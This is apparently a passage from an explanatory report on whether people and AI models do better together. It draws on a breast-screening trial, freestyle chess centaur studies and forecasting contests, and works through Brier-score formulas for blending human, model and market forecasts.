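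EDITH will measure detection and recalls first and interval cancers later. The researchers will also test several AI systems on the trial's mammograms, which could provide the comparison with AI alone that MASAI lacks. Enrollment is due to continue until November 2028.

The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The NHS will change its screening process only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

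## Chess and forecasting: what happens as the model improves

EDITH's results will take years, and AI models will keep improving in the meantime. A combination that beats both the radiologist and the model today may stop doing so once the model is much better. Chess and forecasting give some idea of what to expect, because performance in both is scored and models have far surpassed people in chess and roughly caught up with professionals in forecasting.

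### People with chess engines

A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults an engine during the game. Kasparov had earlier beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 without computers, but their match with engines ended 3–3. The engines may have cancelled out Kasparov's tactical advantage, but six games are too few to tell. No engine played alone, so the match can't show synergy.

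Freestyle chess, which came later, let teams combine several engines and several people, as Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* In the best-known example, from a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three computers beat teams of grandmasters that had better hardware. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process is better than a strong computer alone, but one team's success is weak evidence for such a general claim.

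The full series of tournaments is better evidence. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes eight freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008, which people and engines could enter separately or together. Human-engine teams, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although engines were already stronger than any person. But the tournaments were not controlled experiments. A centaur team could run its engine on a better computer than an engine-only entrant had, and if most of the strong entrants were centaurs, one of them would probably win even if the people added nothing.

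*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Skill at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at playing with an engine. Some people were persistently better than others at working with engines, so the amateurs' win in 2005 is less surprising than it seems. But a player who beats other centaurs may still lose to the best engine.

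### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested what happens as the gap in skill widens by replacing the person with a program. The program, Maia, learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it; otherwise, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, Stockfish, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

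| Evenly matched team | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result at any search depth | 0.501 |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Team managed by a program that simulated how each game would continue | 0.799 |

All four managers achieved synergy. The trained network did better than Stockfish, even though it saw only the position and not the two suggested moves. Knowing the partners' strengths was more useful here than knowing more chess. Stockfish was a far better player and would have scored 0.942 at its greatest search depth by choosing its own moves, but as a manager it may have picked moves that only a player of its own strength could follow up.

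The researchers then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. Stockfish and the trained network both still achieved synergy with the weakest version, but neither did with the other two. The simulating program still achieved large gains, so Maia must sometimes have had the better move, but that program could also predict the opponent's replies, which no real manager can do. The realistic managers failed because, like the radiologists in the knee MRI study, they couldn't tell when to overrule the stronger party.

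Maia played without searching ahead, whereas a person can think for a long time about a difficult position. So the experiment shows how synergy can disappear as the gap grows, but not how large the gap must be before this happens with a real player.

### Whether people still add anything to engines

Measured evidence on current engines is scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven evaluated human-AI synergy. They warn that better human play with AI doesn't establish synergy. For example, four grandmasters improved after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. This augmentation continues without the program, but it doesn't mean the grandmasters could improve AlphaZero's own play.

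Correspondence chess players may use engines and have days to think about a move, but their results don't show what the people contribute. Most games at the top level now end in draws, and two engines running for days without human help might also draw. To measure the human contribution, organizers would have to enter engines that play alone with the same computers and the same time. The freestyle tournaments allowed engines to enter alone, but their results are nearly two decades old.

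### Professional forecasters and bots

More recent measurements come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests in which professionals and AI bots give probabilities for the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
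| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

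The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on ForecastBench, another set of forecasting questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

Prediction markets are harder to match than panels of people. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. They keep reacting to news and to each other, while a panel usually answers once. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of a group of language models with a market price using the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models' score was about twice the market's.

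Even forecasters who know the market price often make predictions that are less accurate than the price itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Among those with enough results on market questions to compare with the price, 442 did worse than the price the benchmark supplied and would have done better by copying it, and none clearly beat it.

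### Equal skill and different forecasts

If people and models are about equally accurate, combining them helps only if their forecasts differ. The Brier score makes this exact. If a blend gives weight *w* to the model and 1 − *w* to the people, its score is

*w* × (model's score) + (1 − *w*) × (people's score) − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*,

where *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. If both score 0.15 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, *D* is 0.04 and a plain average scores 0.14. If they always give the same forecast, *D* is zero and the blend gains nothing.

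The same reasoning suggests that the professionals and bots could easily have achieved synergy in summer 2026. If one team forecasts 45% and the other 55%, the average of their forecasts scores half a point more on Metaculus's scale than the average of their two scores, whatever the outcome. The professionals led by 0.26 points, so the average of the two scores was 0.13 points below theirs. Fairly small disagreements would have made up that difference.

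The teams probably did disagree by that much. In its analysis of the spring season, Metaculus reports that the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of 99 questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A joint forecast would still have required the work of ten professionals, and the gain might have been small.

Adding more models often helps less because their forecasts are similar. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 contributed an unusual amount to the best combinations because its forecasts were less correlated with the others. But low correlation isn't enough if a forecaster is much less accurate. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the best ten.

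### When the model's accuracy is unknown

The calculation for professionals and bots uses their past scores, but a forecaster facing a new kind of question may not have such scores. Byun and Wilder find that she can most easily be sure an AI will help if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers.

The researchers checked this condition using 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. With ordinary instructions, the models' errors were positively correlated with people's errors on both. They then tried to make GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini reason differently from people, for example by telling them to argue against the obvious answer or to correct likely human errors. Only one of the 12 combinations of instructions and tasks made the correlation negative.

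The table shows some of the results. "Person alone" is the error of the human forecasts after statistical recalibration, and the last column is the error of Byun and Wilder's cautious combination.

| Task and instruction | Error correlation | Model alone | Person alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.451 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.50 | 0.216 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
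| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.0285 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.34 | 0.0351 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |
| Survey experiments, depart from its own first reasoning | 0.21 | 0.0185 | 0.00524 | 0.00519 |

On the survey experiments, contrarian instructions made the model less accurate but produced the most accurate combined predictions, with an error 6% below the person's. Telling the model to depart from its own first reasoning reduced its error by about a third, but the combined predictions were no better than with ordinary instructions. These differences are small, but they fit the theory that a model must make different errors from the person's, as well as accurate predictions, to be helpful.

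The correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench probably overstates how far people and GPT-5 make the same mistakes. Suppose every event has a true chance of 70%, and two forecasters each say 65% or 75%, independently and at random. Their mistakes about the chance are unrelated, but their errors measured against what happened have a correlation of about 0.99, because an unlikely outcome makes both look wrong. Adding the model hardly reduced the error, which is more informative than the correlation.

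### Adding a model to a market price

Some combinations of a model's forecast and a market price have beaten both the model and the price. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which several language-model agents search the news and forecast separately. A supervising agent then looks for more evidence to resolve their disagreements. The researchers averaged the system's forecasts with market prices, using weights chosen for each question from the data on the other questions.

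| Questions | AIA Forecaster alone | Market alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, a blend with about a third of the weight on the AI beat both the AI and the market, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. The formula implies that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points. On the ForecastBench questions, where the AI was more accurate, adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse. That result is less certain because it comes from only 76 questions.

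*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also improved on market prices by blending them with a language model's forecasts. It used narrower questions about whether company executives would mention particular words on calls with investors.

Both studies used past questions, so the AI's evidence could contain the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing the suspicious cases hardly changed their results on ForecastBench, but a gain of 0.005 over the market is so small that a few leaks could affect it.

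Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided most of this problem in *ForecastGym* by saving search results while the questions were still open. When they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after the outcomes were known, using filters to exclude later pages, the results from one search service came close to revealing the answer for 92% of those questions.

Their main test covered 144 market questions from September 2026. The market price just before the events scored 0.176, while the best of the four models they compared scored 0.217. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, scored 0.208. Blending the models' forecasts with the market price didn't help, even when the market got most of the weight.

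The formula helps explain why the results differ. A blend beats the market only when (1 − *w*)*D* is larger than the model's score minus the market's. This gap was 0.015 for the AIA Forecaster on heavily traded markets, but 0.041 for the best of the four models in *ForecastGym*. Those models would have needed to disagree with the market more, and in more useful ways, to make up for their lower accuracy. The AIA Forecaster could also run its own searches, while the models in *ForecastGym* had to use saved search results.

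Tao and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to missing information. For one album, no forecast in the search results put first-week sales above 46,000 copies. The market put the chance of sales above 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Better reasoning about the same search results might not have helped much. On standard sports bets, by contrast, the models were almost as accurate as the market.

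When a market price already exists, adding a model takes almost no extra human work, so the cost of a human judgment in the break-even rule is close to zero and even a small gain can be worthwhile. By contrast, a hospital has no market price for a patient's scan and would have to pay someone to read it. The benefit of adding a model to a market may shrink if traders start using the same models, because the price will then already reflect the models' forecasts.

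### How long synergy lasts

If the freestyle results reflect synergy, it lasted at least 11 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Forecasting may move faster. The bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to almost level in about a year, so there has been little time to see what happens once the bots are ahead. When a model is already well ahead, adding people's forecasts can make its predictions worse, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found in the venture tournament described earlier.

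The size of the gap therefore matters more than the number of years since the model caught up. But a large gap doesn't rule out synergy if the person has useful information that the model lacks. In the Brier formula, putting a little weight on the person's forecast helps whenever *D* is larger than her score minus the model's, and her extra information can make *D* that large however far behind she is overall.

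Chess can't show how much a person's private information matters, because both players and their engines see the whole board. An engine can in principle find any move that a person can. Forecasting contests mostly concern public events, so a bot with better search could find much of what the professionals know. In medicine, a better model can learn to read a scan as well as a doctor does, but it won't have what the patient told her unless someone records it and gives it to the model.
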